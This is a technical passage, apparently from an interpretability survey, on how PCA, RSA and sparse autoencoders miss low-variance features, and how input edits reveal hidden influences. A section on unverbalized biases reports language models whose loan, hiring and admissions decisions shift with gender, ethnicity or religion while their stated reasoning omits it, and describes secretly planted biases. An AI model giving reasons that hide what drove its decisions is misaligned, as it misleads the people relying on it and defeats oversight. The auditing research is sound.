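For example, suppose a layer outputs two numbers, $3a$ and $b$, where $a$ and $b$ are independent and equally likely to be −1 or 1. Their variances are 9 and 1, so $a$ explains 90% of the total variance and $b$ explains 10%. The first principal component is $a$. Yet the next layer can recover $b$ exactly, and it can give $b$ as much effect as $a$ by weighting $b$ three times as heavily as $3a$. A feature's variance depends on how far it moves the activations, but its effect also depends on how much later layers amplify or suppress that movement.

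### An easy feature and a hard one

Lampinen and colleagues trained a four-layer network on 32-bit inputs to produce two outputs. The easy output copied one bit, and the hard output was the sum of four other bits modulo 2, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. The other 27 bits were noise. After training, the network was perfectly accurate on both features for unseen inputs.

Lampinen and colleagues then examined the last layer before the outputs. *Representation biases*, their later account of the experiment, reports that the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance there and the hard one only about 5%. Because variance grows with the square of distance, this tenfold gap means the easy feature moved the activations roughly three times as far. Most units responded to the easy feature, and even units that carried information about the hard feature tended to respond more to the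 easy one.

The network learned the easy feature almost immediately, and a linear probe could decode it with at least 98% accuracy before any training. But the variance due to the easy feature kept growing long after the network had learned it, especially while the network was improving on the hard feature.

To check that the network used what the regression had found, Lampinen and colleagues took the difference between the activations predicted with a feature present and with it absent, then added or subtracted multiples of that difference. They could flip the network's answer for either feature on every input, and only extremely large changes also affected its answer for the other feature. Flipping the answer for the hard feature took a smaller change. The hard feature therefore had influence despite its weak representation, and a small disturbance was more likely to change the network's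 answer for it than for the easy feature.

### Why the hard feature explains less

Part of the gap comes from the order in which the network learns the features. When Lampinen and colleagues trained the network on the hard feature first and added the easy one later, the gap narrowed, although the easy feature still dominated. Training on the easy feature first made little difference, since the network learns it first anyway.

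Another part of the weakness comes from the number of ways to encode a hard feature. The two hidden units used earlier, $\text{ReLU}(a - b)$ and $\text{ReLU}(b - a)$, serve only to compute XOR. Yet if $a$ and $b$ are random bits, XOR explains only a third of the variance in each unit. The rest comes from the difference between $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, which doesn't affect the answer. A network could instead compute XOR with one unit for "$a$ or $b$" and another for "$a$ and $b$", subtracting the second from the first. XOR would again explain a third of the variance in each unit, but the rest would come from the difference between $(0, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$. By contrast, $a$ explains all the variance in a unit that simply copies it.

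Lampinen and colleagues allowed for every such encoding by replacing the single value of the hard feature in their regression with a separate label for each pattern of the relevant bits (four bits have 16 patterns). The gap remained large when the network had learned both features at the same time. It vanished when the network had learned the hard feature first, and some hard features even scored slightly higher than the easy ones. This analysis requires knowing in advance which bits matter, so it helps explain the bias but cannot find an unknown feature.

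A rare feature, present in 10% of the training examples, also explained less variance than an equally difficult one present in 50%, although the network computed both perfectly. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the network learns rare features later because they affect fewer training updates. Some of the difference may come from how variance depends on frequency. The variance of a yes-or-no feature with frequency $p$ is proportional to $p(1 - p)$, so the rare feature would explain only 36% as much variance as the common one even if both shifted the activations by the same amount.

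### Transformers and image networks

The bias is common but doesn't always favour the simplest feature. Lampinen and colleagues trained transformers to read strings of letters and report several facts about them in sequence. In the part of the network that produces the answers, simpler features and those reported earlier generally explained more variance. In the part that reads the input, no feature explained much variance, but features that involved more letters tended to explain more.

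With strings of nested brackets, the type of the first bracket dominated near the output, while nesting depth dominated in the part that reads the input. With English sentences, a noun's identity explained more variance near the output than whether it was singular or plural, probably because there are more nouns than grammatical numbers.

The clearest exception came from image networks trained to report an object's colour, texture and shape. Convolutional networks represented colour most strongly, as expected from its simplicity, but ResNets, which add shortcuts between layers, represented shape most strongly, although they too learned colour first. When the images contained three objects and the task included comparing two of them, both types of network represented simple properties more strongly than relations such as "same colour". These differences in strength had mostly faded by the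 layer before the output.

Changes to the training procedure can also reverse the bias. In the networks trained on bits, combining Adam, a common training algorithm, with dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, eventually gave the hard feature a slight advantage. Correcting for the bias in a large network is therefore difficult, because nobody can predict which features the bias will favour.

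All these networks were small and trained on artificial tasks. Lampinen and colleagues cite a study in which Fel and colleagues found that ResNets trained on ordinary photographs learned simpler features earlier, and that these features tended to matter more to the networks' decisions. Variance may therefore be a better guide to influence in realistic networks than in the artificial tasks, which deliberately gave easy and hard features equal roles.

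### Principal components and similarity scores

Researchers often plot the first two principal components to see how a network organises its inputs. For the network trained on bits, this plot shows two clusters, one for each value of the easy feature, and no visible trace of the hard one. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only these two components, the network still got the easy feature right every time, but its accuracy on the hard one dropped to chance and stayed there until they kept at least four components. Training the network on more easy features pushed the hard feature into even later components.

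Representational similarity analysis (RSA) has a related problem. It compares two networks by measuring the distance between activations for every pair of inputs in each network, then correlating the two lists of distances. The table shows how this can go wrong, with squared distances for the two ways of computing XOR and for a network that only copies $a$.

| Pair of inputs $(a, b)$ | XOR by subtraction | XOR by "or" and "and" | Copy of $a$ |
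|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) and (1, 1) | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| (0, 0) and (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 0) and (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 1) and (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 1) and (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The two XOR networks have a correlation of −1 with each other, and each has a correlation of 0 with the network that copies $a$. By this measure, two networks that compute the same function are less alike than either is to a network that computes a different one.

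Lampinen and colleagues found the same pattern in trained networks. Some pairs of networks that both computed sums modulo 2 looked less similar to each other than to networks that computed only easy features. A network trained on an easy and a hard feature looked very similar to one trained on the easy feature alone, and very different from one trained on the hard feature alone. They got similar results when they replaced straight-line distance with cosine distance, which ignores the overall size of the activations.

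These biases matter for neuroscience too, because researchers use RSA and regression to compare networks with brains. In *Representation biases*, Lampinen and colleagues question the common practice of using one person's neural activity as the benchmark for how well any model could predict another's. Two brains might compute the same thing in incompatible formats, so a model could reach the benchmark and still miss part of the computation. Whether brains have the same biases is an open question.

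### What sparse autoencoders leave out

Sparse autoencoders are trained to reconstruct activations with as little squared error as possible, while limiting how many learned features are active at once. Omitting a feature that explains 50% of the variance adds ten times as much error as omitting one that explains 5%. Lampinen and colleagues predicted in 2024 that sparse autoencoders might therefore neglect low-variance features, but didn't test this.

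Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested four types of sparse autoencoder on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features, about 20 of them active at a time. They gave each autoencoder the correct dictionary size and number of active features. Some features were active in 6% of examples and others in only a few per million. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features and the fourth recovered 43%. Nearly all of the recovered features were among the most frequent.

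Features can also be lost for reasons other than low variance. When Korznikov and colleagues made all 3,200 features equally frequent, the type of autoencoder that had done best recovered 99.9% of them. Another type recovered only 3 but still explained about 67% of the variance, so an autoencoder can evidently approximate the activations well using the wrong features. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) argues on theoretical grounds that features that overlap with many others come out too small, and that some vanish.

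Nobody knows the true list of features in real language models, but researchers can study the error that sparse autoencoders make when reconstructing a model's activations. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) found that larger autoencoders mostly had high error on the same passages of text as smaller ones. A linear function of the original activations could predict between 15% and 72% of the error's variance, depending on the autoencoder, and they think this predictable part includes features that a larger autoencoder would eventually learn. With the number of active features held fixed, the remaining error in the middle layers stayed roughly constant as autoencoders grew.

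When Engels and colleagues ran the language model on altered activations, both parts of the autoencoder's error worsened the model's predictions in proportion to their size. This result shows that the autoencoder omits something the model uses, but not which features are missing.

The standard score can hide how much is missing. Many language models produce a few enormous activation values that barely depend on the input, and Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that these can put 70–99.9% of the variance in the middle layers along a single direction. If that direction holds a share $w$ of the variance and the autoencoder reproduces it almost perfectly, then

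$$\frac{\text{unexplained share outside that direction}}{\text{unexplained share overall}} \approx \frac{1}{1 - w}$$

For Qwen-2.5-7B, an open language model, the autoencoder explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33.0% of the variance outside the main direction unexplained, about 890 times the reported error. The direction with by far the most variance in these models therefore contains little of the information that distinguishes inputs.

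Removing the main direction before training the autoencoder reduced the error on the remaining variance by 33.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B, but by only 0.8–4.9% in the other models that Delisle and Tan tested. It also made the results more consistent. With the usual training in five of the models, between 43.5 and 48 of the 50 features whose removal did the most damage had no match in an autoencoder trained from a different random start, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 features chosen at random.

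### Spurious correlations in the dictionary

Sparse autoencoders can still reveal unsuspected influences. In *BlueGlass* (2025), a person inspected the image regions that most strongly activated each feature of a sparse autoencoder trained on an object detector. One feature responded to hands, similar to the anglers' fingers that helped identify the fish. *Position* (2025) recommends sparse autoencoders for discovering unknown concepts. But the top images show only what activates a feature, and testing whether the detector's output depends on that feature requires a separate intervention.

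Correlated data make the search harder, and a spurious signal is by definition correlated with something else. In the small artificial models of *Sparse but Wrong* (2025), autoencoders learned versions of features that each contained a bit of another, correlated feature. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, give the hypothetical example of an autoencoder trained on text where profession and gender nearly always go together. It might learn one feature for both, and editing that feature might fail on text where profession and gender don't follow that pattern.

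The Spurious Correlation Removal benchmark is meant to measure how well autoencoders separate such features. As *Aligned Training* (2026) explains, researchers train a classifier to predict a target, such as profession, from data in which it is correlated with gender. They then switch off the autoencoder features that encode gender and measure the classifier's accuracy on balanced data. If gender has its own features, accuracy on profession should improve.

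*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) recommends against using this benchmark. When the test switched off 500 features, scores fell as training continued, which would imply that an untrained autoencoder is better than a trained one. With the usual 10 features, scores still fell for two of the four autoencoders tested. On artificial data with known features, better autoencoders tended to score lower when the test switched off many features. Even a reliable version of the test would only partly address missed influences, because it uses gender labels to choose which features to switch off.

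Korznikov and colleagues trained autoencoders with some components fixed at random values. These scored nearly as well as normal autoencoders on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and on predicting labelled concepts (0.69 against 0.72), so high scores on these tests are weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the features the network uses.

### Computing on encrypted data

In these experiments, the hard feature was faint but still readable. Homomorphic encryption is a more extreme case because it lets a system compute with deliberately unreadable information. *FHEON* (2025) describes it as a way to compute directly on encrypted data, so that decrypting the result gives the same answer as computing on the original data. Craig Gentry showed in 2009 that this is possible for arbitrary computations.

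A very limited version needs only XOR. Encrypt the bit $a$ as $a \text{ XOR } k$ and the bit $b$ as $b \text{ XOR } m$, where $k$ and $m$ are secret random bits chosen afresh each time. A machine without the keys can combine the two encrypted bits:

$$(a \text{ XOR } k) \text{ XOR } (b \text{ XOR } m) = (a \text{ XOR } b) \text{ XOR } (k \text{ XOR } m)$$

The owner of the keys removes $k \text{ XOR } m$ and recovers $a \text{ XOR } b$. To anyone else, every bit in the machine looks like a coin toss, and no probe trained on those bits could recover $a$, $b$ or the answer. Gentry's scheme goes further and supports any sequence of logical operations, but its security depends on decryption without the key being impractical rather than impossible.

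Lampinen and colleagues use homomorphic encryption to argue that a system can compute systematically with features that have no straightforward format at any step. If so, failing to find a feature in the activations cannot prove that the system doesn't use it, no matter how good the label or how flexible the probe.

The argument is sound in principle, but it probably has little bearing on ordinary trained networks. Lampinen and colleagues note that homomorphic encryption is too slow for many practical uses, and suggest that such constraints may push learning systems towards simpler formats. *CryptoUNets* (2025) reports that work applying it to neural networks has mostly been limited to running them, and that many doubt training under encryption is practical. Engineers impose the encryption in that work, and it would be much more surprising if ordinary training produced an encryption scheme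 by itself.

In the usual encrypted set-up, the user decrypts the result on their own computer. An ordinary network has to produce a readable answer itself, so if it kept its features encrypted internally, it would have to decrypt them before its output. Anyone with access to its weights would then have the means of decryption, even if it were hard to recognise. Most classifiers also end with a linear layer, so whatever the answer depends on must be in a fairly simple format just before that layer. The onion representations in small GRUs are probably a more realistic example of a hidden format, and a probe designed for that format could read them.

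Encryption also doesn't hide an input's influence from someone who can change that input. Flipping $a$ in the example still flips the decrypted answer, so a counterfactual test would detect the influence without reading any activations.

### What changes once someone names the feature

The most obvious objection to these results is that a linear probe could still find the hard feature if it were trained on the right label. In the network trained on bits, the last layer already recovers the feature with a weighted sum and gets the right answer every time. The feature explains only 5% of the variance, but a probe can compensate by using larger weights.

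Labels also seem to help more than a dictionary of learned features. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared probes trained on sparse-autoencoder features with standard probes on 113 labelled datasets. Adding the autoencoder probes to the available methods slightly reduced performance under ordinary conditions, and didn't help when data were scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled. The autoencoder probes also often generalised worse to altered inputs. The autoencoders revealed some spurious correlations in the datasets, but simpler methods gave similar results.

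Coming up with the label is difficult. Someone who knew that the hard feature was the sum of four bits modulo 2, but not which four, would have 35,960 groups to try, and a computer could easily test them all. Someone who knew only that the network computed some function of its 32 inputs would have no such list, and a language model's inputs are far more varied. The artificial task makes naming the feature look easier than it usually is, because the hard feature has its own output. Lampinen and colleagues recommend characterising a system's behaviour as completely as possible, since an analyst who knows that the network outputs the hard feature will notice that the main principal components don't account for that output.

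Another reply is that the variance gap isn't a bias, because easy and hard features require different computations and so perhaps should look different. The gap also makes the hard feature easier to disturb and affects what later systems learn. Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on the network's activations, with an easy and a hard feature that predicted the new label equally well. When both features were highly predictive, the classifiers relied more on the easy one.

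Lampinen and colleagues are sympathetic to this reply, and say their main concern is the conclusions people draw from variance. That concern seems right. Variance indicates something about how robust a feature is and how likely a later system is to use it, but the network trained on bits depended completely on a feature that explained about 5% of the variance. Testing the features that PCA or an autoencoder finds can rule out false alarms, but it won't recover a feature that neither of them found.

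## Finding missed influences by changing the input

Changing the input and running the network again can reveal influences that attribution, probes and autoencoders miss, but it is hard to know what to change. Trying every possible change requires no guess about what matters, but soon takes too much computation. Testing a list of suspected influences takes much less, though it reveals only influences on the list.

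### Repeated queries

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that attribution scores can be no better than guesswork in the worst case, and propose querying the network many times instead. To test one feature, they hold the others fixed, draw random values for it from a range of width $\delta$ next to its actual value, and run the network on each. If any of these values changes the output, the feature is influential.

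The guarantee depends on a limit $L$ on how fast the output can change. If some value in the range changes the output by $\varepsilon$, then all values within $\varepsilon / L$ of it must change the output at least a little. A random draw lands in that stretch with probability $2\varepsilon / (L\delta)$, so the probability that at least one of $n$ draws detects the influence is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

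With $L = 1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, each draw has a 40% chance, and five draws detect the influence 92% of the time. (If the largest change occurs at the very edge of the range, only half of the stretch lies inside it and the chance per draw is lower.)

A positive result is conclusive because the output did change. A negative result shows only that a change as large as $\varepsilon$ within that range is unlikely for the input tested. It also depends on $L$, which is rarely known for a trained network and may be large. At $L = 100$, detecting the same influence 90% of the time takes about 575 queries instead of five.

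The number of queries needed grows much faster when several features vary together. The stretch becomes a small cube, and with $p$ features a random draw lands in it with probability $(2\varepsilon / L\delta)^p$. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that 90% detection takes roughly 20,000 queries for 10 features, such as the pixels under a watermark, and by the same formula 20 features would take about 209 million. They also prove that no other way of choosing the queries does much better in the worst case, although real networks may have structure that a cleverer search could use.

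### Changing inputs in groups

Testing the 10 features separately would take only about 50 queries, but it would miss saturated inputs, such as three insults in a film review, each enough on its own for a negative verdict. Someone who doesn't know which words matter in a 100-word review has 4,950 pairs, 161,700 groups of three and about 3.9 million groups of four to test.

If deleting more words never reverses a change in the verdict, a shortcut is to delete every word and then restore them one at a time, keeping a restored word only if the verdict stays changed. After about 100 queries, the words still missing are a group whose deletion changes the verdict, and restoring any one of them would change it back.

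This shortcut fails on the XNOR network because changing the second input undoes the effect of changing the first, so testing the pair together would show no effect. A thorough search therefore has to try groups of different sizes. The shortcut also starts from a blank review, which may never have appeared in the network's training data, so the network's output for it may mean little.

Another way to choose which words to change together is by a property they share, such as tone. Rewriting a casual letter in formal language changes dozens of words at once, so someone who suspects that tone matters can test it with a single edit. This works even when no single word carries the influence. Someone still has to suspect tone first, but researchers have recently started to use language models to automate proposing properties to test.

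### A pipeline that proposes its own suspects

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, but that reasoning may leave out something that influenced the decision. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) looks for unverbalized biases, which are factors that systematically shift a model's decisions but that the model doesn't cite in its reasoning. The paper uses "bias" for any systematic shift, whether or not it is unfair. Its pipeline needs only the model's answers, not its internal activity.

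In one task, the tested model acts as a bank's loan officer and approves or rejects 2,500 synthetic applications. The pipeline sorts the applications into 10 clusters of similar texts and picks three from each. OpenAI's o3 model receives these 30 applications, without the tested model's decisions, and lists properties that might sway a decision. Its prompt directs it towards factors that a biased or dishonest person might use without admitting it. For each property, o3 writes one instruction for adding it to an application and one for removing it.

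A cheaper language model then follows these instructions to write two versions of each application, which should differ only in that property. Another model rates a sample of the pairs on a five-point scale, and the pipeline drops the property unless at least 75% of the pairs score 4 or 5. For loans, o3 proposed 256 properties. Removing duplicates left 191, and the quality check left 152.

The pipeline next checks the tested model's stated reasoning. It drops any property that the model cites as a reason in more than 30% of its answers to the original applications, because anyone reading the answers would already know about it. Repeating a fact from the application doesn't count as citing it, but dismissing it as irrelevant does. For Claude Sonnet 4, this check removed 68 of the 152 properties. The pipeline later repeats the check on pairs whose two versions got different decisions, since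 only those pairs are evidence that the property mattered. The repeat check removed another 59 in the first round of testing.

For the remaining properties, the pipeline uses McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no outcomes. Let $b$ be the number of pairs in which the model approves only the version with the property, and $c$ the number in which it approves only the version without it. If the property has no systematic effect, each changed decision is equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The test measures how far the split departs from that:

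$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b - c)^2}{b + c}$$

Testing 84 properties at the usual 5% threshold would produce about four false alarms. Arcuschin and colleagues therefore apply the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests, lowering it to about 0.06% for each property.

To save money, the pipeline starts with 20 applications per cluster and doubles the number at each stage. Checking the results repeatedly raises the chance of a false alarm, so the early thresholds are stricter. After a quarter of the data, a result must be twice as many standard errors from zero as at the end to count as significant. The pipeline also stops testing a property once its chance of eventually reaching significance, estimated by simulation, falls below 1%. Together these rules cut the cost by about a third.

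### Seven models and three kinds of decision

Arcuschin and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1, QwQ-32B, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 3 12B and Gemma 3 27B. These are no longer the newest models. Besides deciding on loans, the models chose which of 1,336 job candidates to interview and which of 1,500 synthetic university applicants to admit. The table shows how many of the seven models had each unverbalized bias.

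| Task | Favours women | Favours racial or ethnic minorities | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 5 | 5 | Spanish skills (1) |
| Loans | 5 | 2 | Good English (3), formal tone (2), minority religion (1) |
| University admissions | 3 | 4 | none |

The effects were small, ranging from 1.5 to 6 percentage points and averaging 3.4. Karvonen and Marks had already found by hand the gender and race effects in hiring, using the same résumés, so the fact that the pipeline detected them again is some evidence that it works. The effects of language and tone are more interesting here because earlier researchers hadn't listed them for these tasks.

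In most cases, the models cited what influenced them. Arcuschin and colleagues compared QwQ-32B with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which has the same base model but lacks QwQ's extra training in reasoning. About 100 properties significantly shifted each model's loan decisions, and each model cited all but three often enough for the pipeline to discard them. Many of the cited properties are probably obvious factors, such as income, so the figure doesn't show that the models' reasoning reliably reveals sensitive ones. In hiring, giving a candidate an address in the employer's city rather than a distant country raised the acceptance rate by 20 percentage points. This effect was much larger than any unverbalized bias, and the models openly discussed it.

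A model can also have few unverbalized biases because its answers mention more of the properties that might bias it. Grok 4.1 Fast had no unverbalized biases in admissions, but the pipeline dropped 87% of the candidate properties before testing because they appeared in the model's ordinary answers. Its reasoning included guesses about applicants' ethnicity based on their names, and sometimes treated ethnicity as a point in their favour.

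### The religion example as a count of decisions

In the loan task, one pair of edits changed a single sentence about the applicant's religious affiliation. Over 2,500 applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, a net difference of $0.037 \times 2{,}500 \approx 92$ approvals.

More than 92 decisions changed, because some changed in the opposite direction. Arcuschin and colleagues report a p-value of $9.15 \times 10^{-7}$, which corresponds to a $\chi^2$ of about 24. Putting $b - c = 92$ into the formula gives $b + c \approx 350$. So the model changed its decision on roughly 350 applications, about 220 times in favour of the minority religion and 130 times against it. (One of their tables marks this result as stopped early, so the test may have used somewhat fewer than 2,500 applications, and these counts would then be smaller.)

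Many of the 350 changes probably had nothing to do with religion. The model's answers were partly random and it judged each version only once, so some decisions would probably have changed after any trivial edit. Random changes should go in both directions about equally, which is why the test measures the imbalance. The 92 is therefore good evidence of an overall effect, but it can't identify the applicants whom religion affected. Even the two applications that the paper prints as an illustration might have received different decisions by chance.

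This also affects the claim that the bias is unverbalized. The model cited religion in 12.4% of the cases where its decision changed, or about 44 of 350. In the extreme case, where religion caused only 92 of the changes and all 44 citations came from those, the model would have cited religion in nearly half of the cases where it mattered. The true figure is probably lower, but a 30% threshold is more lenient than it sounds when most of the changes may be random.

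In the printed example, the model treats the same debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem in one version and a minor concern in the other. Someone who read either answer alone would find a plausible financial argument and no sign that religion mattered. For the ethnicity edit, which had a larger effect of 6 points, the model cited ethnicity in only 1.7% of the changed decisions, so it is much safer to conclude in that case that the model leaves the factor unmentioned.

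### UNMASK and the difference between a pattern in the data and a pattern in the network

Older text classifiers don't write out any reasoning, but auditors can often search their training data for spurious signals. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) does this for BERT and RoBERTa, two small language models trained to label pairs of sentences, each made up of a premise and a hypothesis. The label is "entailment" if the hypothesis follows from the premise, "contradiction" if it conflicts with it, and "neutral" otherwise.

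A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a line of code that returns true or false for any pair of sentences, so a computer can check it on every example. One pattern is that the two sentences share more than two words. The model proposed 625 patterns, and 172 remained after duplicates and faulty code were removed. Ravuru and Srivastava tested which of these were associated with a label in one part of the data and again in another, and kept the top ten.

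These associations are in the data, but a network may not have learned them. To check, UNMASK uses counter-evidence examples, in which the pattern is present but its usual label is wrong. For example, two sentences can share most of their words without one following from the other. If the network predicts "entailment" more often for such pairs than for pairs without the overlap, it may be relying on the overlap. All ten patterns passed this check for both networks.

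The screen can't establish influence by itself, because sentence pairs that share many words may also have other things in common. UNMASK therefore runs a counterfactual test, in which GPT-4o edits an example to remove the pattern while preserving the relationship between the sentences. The code checks that the pattern is gone, and a second language model checks the meaning. If either check fails, GPT-4o gets feedback and tries again. Ravuru and Srivastava then measure how far the network's probability for the associated label falls. They call the pattern exploited if the average fall is statistically significant and larger than a preset minimum.

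This confirmed nine of the ten patterns for BERT and six for RoBERTa. The table shows five of them.

| Pattern | Associated label | Average change (points) | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | entailment | −15.0 | yes | yes |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | neutral | −11.1 | yes | yes |
| Negation in the hypothesis | contradiction | −7.9 | yes | yes |
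| "There", "is", "are" or "was" in the premise, "no" or "none" in the hypothesis | contradiction | −6.8 | yes | no |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise, "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | contradiction | −7.4 | no | no |

The last pattern had the strongest association with its label of all ten but failed the test. Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that a strong association in the data doesn't guarantee that a network uses it. That is true in general, but this pattern is a poor example because it occurs in only about 1% of contradictions, so the test probably had too few examples to reach significance. Its average change was close to that of negation, which passed, and the networks may well use it.

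Their results on film reviews raise a bigger doubt, because it is hard to believe that a sentiment classifier ignores the word "stupid". The patterns there were mostly words such as "stupid", "worst" and "brilliant". UNMASK could test 13 of the patterns and classified none as exploited by BERT. Removing a pattern changed the probability by less than one point on average. Ravuru and Srivastava consider this the correct result because a sentiment classifier should measure such words, so they aren't spurious, but a pattern can be influential without being spurious.

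Saturation seems a more likely explanation. A review that says "stupid" usually contains other negative words, and an edit that has to keep the review negative may swap one insult for another, leaving the classifier with as much negative evidence as before. So a counterfactual test can also miss an influential input if the edit removes one member of a redundant group but leaves the others or adds a substitute.

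When several verified patterns occur in the same text, UNMASK removes them together. This helps with redundancy, but the fall in probability then reflects the whole edit and is an upper limit on what each pattern contributes. On a dataset of toxic online comments, all ten patterns passed when UNMASK removed them together, with falls of 24 to 67 points. When it removed them one at a time, the interjection pattern no longer passed for BERT.

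### Searching without a named candidate

Both pipelines start with a fixed list of candidate influences. *UNBOX* (Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the network's responses to guide the search. It studies image classifiers that outsiders can query but not inspect, and looks for descriptions of images that a classifier assigns to a given class with high confidence.

The search starts with a text prompt, which an image generator turns into an image. The classifier then returns its probability for the target class, and UNBOX uses this number to produce two written instructions. One depends on whether the probability has risen or fallen relative to a moving average of earlier attempts. The other is to rewrite more of the prompt the further the probability is from a high target. One language model uses these instructions to suggest changes to the prompt, another makes them, and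 the cycle repeats. UNBOX keeps a record of the prompts and words that scored well, partly to avoid losing good ideas between attempts, and returns a ranked list of words at the end.

Suppose a classifier recognises a species of fish partly by the fingers of anglers. UNBOX might discover this without anyone suspecting fingers in advance. If a prompt about a fishing trip scored better than one about a fish in a river, later prompts could describe people holding fish, and "hand" might end up on the list of words UNBOX finds. Carnemolla and colleagues report that these words reveal spurious correlations in two standard datasets, one of birds and one of faces, and that UNBOX is competitive with methods that have access to a network's internals.

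A high-scoring word is only a candidate influence. The image generator learned from ordinary pictures, so a prompt that mentions a seagull will often produce an image that includes the sea, and the score can't show which of the two raised it. An auditor would need a second test with the same bird on land. Saturation can also hide influences here, because once a plain picture of the fish scores nearly 100%, the search may not look further, even if fingers alone would have been enough. The search also needs scores that improve gradually. A red square in one corner could decide the class, but no prompt would score any better until one happened to include the square.

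### Edits that change more than one thing

A counterfactual test needs an edit that changes the suspected property and nothing else. Arcuschin and colleagues found that such edits are often difficult to make. To test whether models favour long résumés, their pipeline had a language model lengthen or shorten them. The shortened résumés lost about a third of their text and many of the candidate's accomplishments, so an employer could reasonably prefer the longer versions. Edits that replaced an elite university with a community college often also replaced a bachelor's degree with a lower one.

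The quality check dropped both properties. It dropped 42% of the candidates across the three tasks and 65% in hiring. Age was among those dropped in hiring because the edits signalled it by adding or removing years of experience, so the main test never covered age discrimination in hiring. A better edit, such as stating a date of birth, might have isolated age more cleanly. But length and content are hard to separate with any edit, and a check that requires clean pairs will discard such influences.

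Some edits that change more than the intended feature also pass the automatic check. In the example for formal tone, the casual applicant wants a loan to "take a nice vacation", while the formal one wants a much-needed break for themselves and their family. The model might have responded to the mention of family rather than the tone. One of the researchers rated 75 pairs by hand, and these ratings were within one point of the automatic check in 80% of cases, so the check could still make a fair number of mistakes.

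Even if each edit changes only the intended attribute, the inputs can still be unrealistic. The printed example for ethnicity is a janitor with an income of \$156,564 who wants to borrow \$115,486 for a motorcycle. The model treated this income as suspicious in one version and impressive in the other. If the change wasn't random, ethnicity did influence the model on this application. But it might matter less in ordinary applications, where the numbers make sense, so testing real applications would help more here than making the edits cleaner.

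### Small effects and effects that cancel

Arcuschin and colleagues calculate that an effect must be about 4.6 percentage points for McNemar's test to detect it 80% of the time, given 1,600 pairs, a fifth of which change the decision, and a significance threshold of 0.1%. That is larger than the average effect they found, so they probably missed many others of similar size. For example, all five runs of the loan task on Gemma 3 12B found a gender effect, but only two found the ethnicity effect. Halving the detectable effect takes four times as many pairs, and detecting an effect of 1 point would take about 34,000.

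Measuring probabilities, as UNMASK does, should help detect small effects. An edit that lowers the probability of approval from 90% to 80% usually leaves the decision unchanged, so a single yes-or-no answer rarely shows the effect.

More data won't help if the effects cancel. Suppose that mentioning a religion helps 100 applicants and hurts 100 others, perhaps depending on where they live. Then $b = c$, and the test finds nothing even though religion decided 200 applications. The Shapley value of an XNOR input is zero for a similar reason. An auditor could detect such an influence by counting the decisions that change in either direction and comparing that count with the number that change after a trivial edit. The auditor could also test groups of similar applicants separately, but would have to guess the right groups or test many.

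### Influences that nobody proposes

Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that their pipeline can't detect an influence unless the language model proposes it. They ask the model what a biased person might use, which is sensible for finding discrimination but poorly suited to finding influences that would never occur to a person. They also show it only 30 inputs. If a property appears in 1% of applications, a random sample of 30 has about a 26% chance of including it, though the model may also propose properties that aren't in the sample.

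UNMASK also requires each pattern to be expressible as a line of code, which Ravuru and Srivastava note excludes topic, style and other properties of meaning. In one part of a dataset of human preferences between answers, none of their 95 candidate patterns passed the statistical tests, and they can't tell whether that part contains no such signal or one that their patterns can't express. In the toxic comments, six of the ten patterns mentioned groups of people and together covered six of the eight identities that the dataset's creators had labelled. UNMASK missed male and female, though neither seems obscure. A simpler method based on single words recovered none of the eight, because its top ten words were all insults.

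Tests with planted biases can fail to reveal that a pipeline misses influences its generator never proposes. Arcuschin and colleagues instructed Gemma 3 27B to favour or reject applicants with certain properties, either secretly or openly. Their pipeline detected 34 of the 40 secret biases and correctly filtered out all 40 open ones. It missed the other six because the model that checks the reasoning wrongly classified them as cited by Gemma. But all 20 properties came from the pipeline's own earlier list of candidates, so the 85% detection rate applies only to influences that the generator had already proposed. A harder test would plant properties that someone else had chosen and count how many the generator proposed.

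Arcuschin and colleagues suggest adding proposals from experts in the field, or an evolutionary search that keeps and varies the most promising candidates. Running the generator again can find candidates that it missed by chance, but not ones that it would never propose. Random queries require no proposals and are practical for a handful of features. But a long document or a photograph can be changed in so many ways that even millions of queries without an effect would be weak evidence that nothing else matters.

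## Finding missed influences inside the network

Researchers who edit inputs can miss any influence they don't think to edit. Inside the network, they have a fixed list of places to look, because every influence has to pass through components such as neurons and attention heads (the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens). They still need two inputs that produce different outputs, but they don't need to know which property causes the difference. But the list can be very long. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations in the large language model Chinchilla 70B for a single 1,024-token prompt.

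### Swapping activations in a small adder

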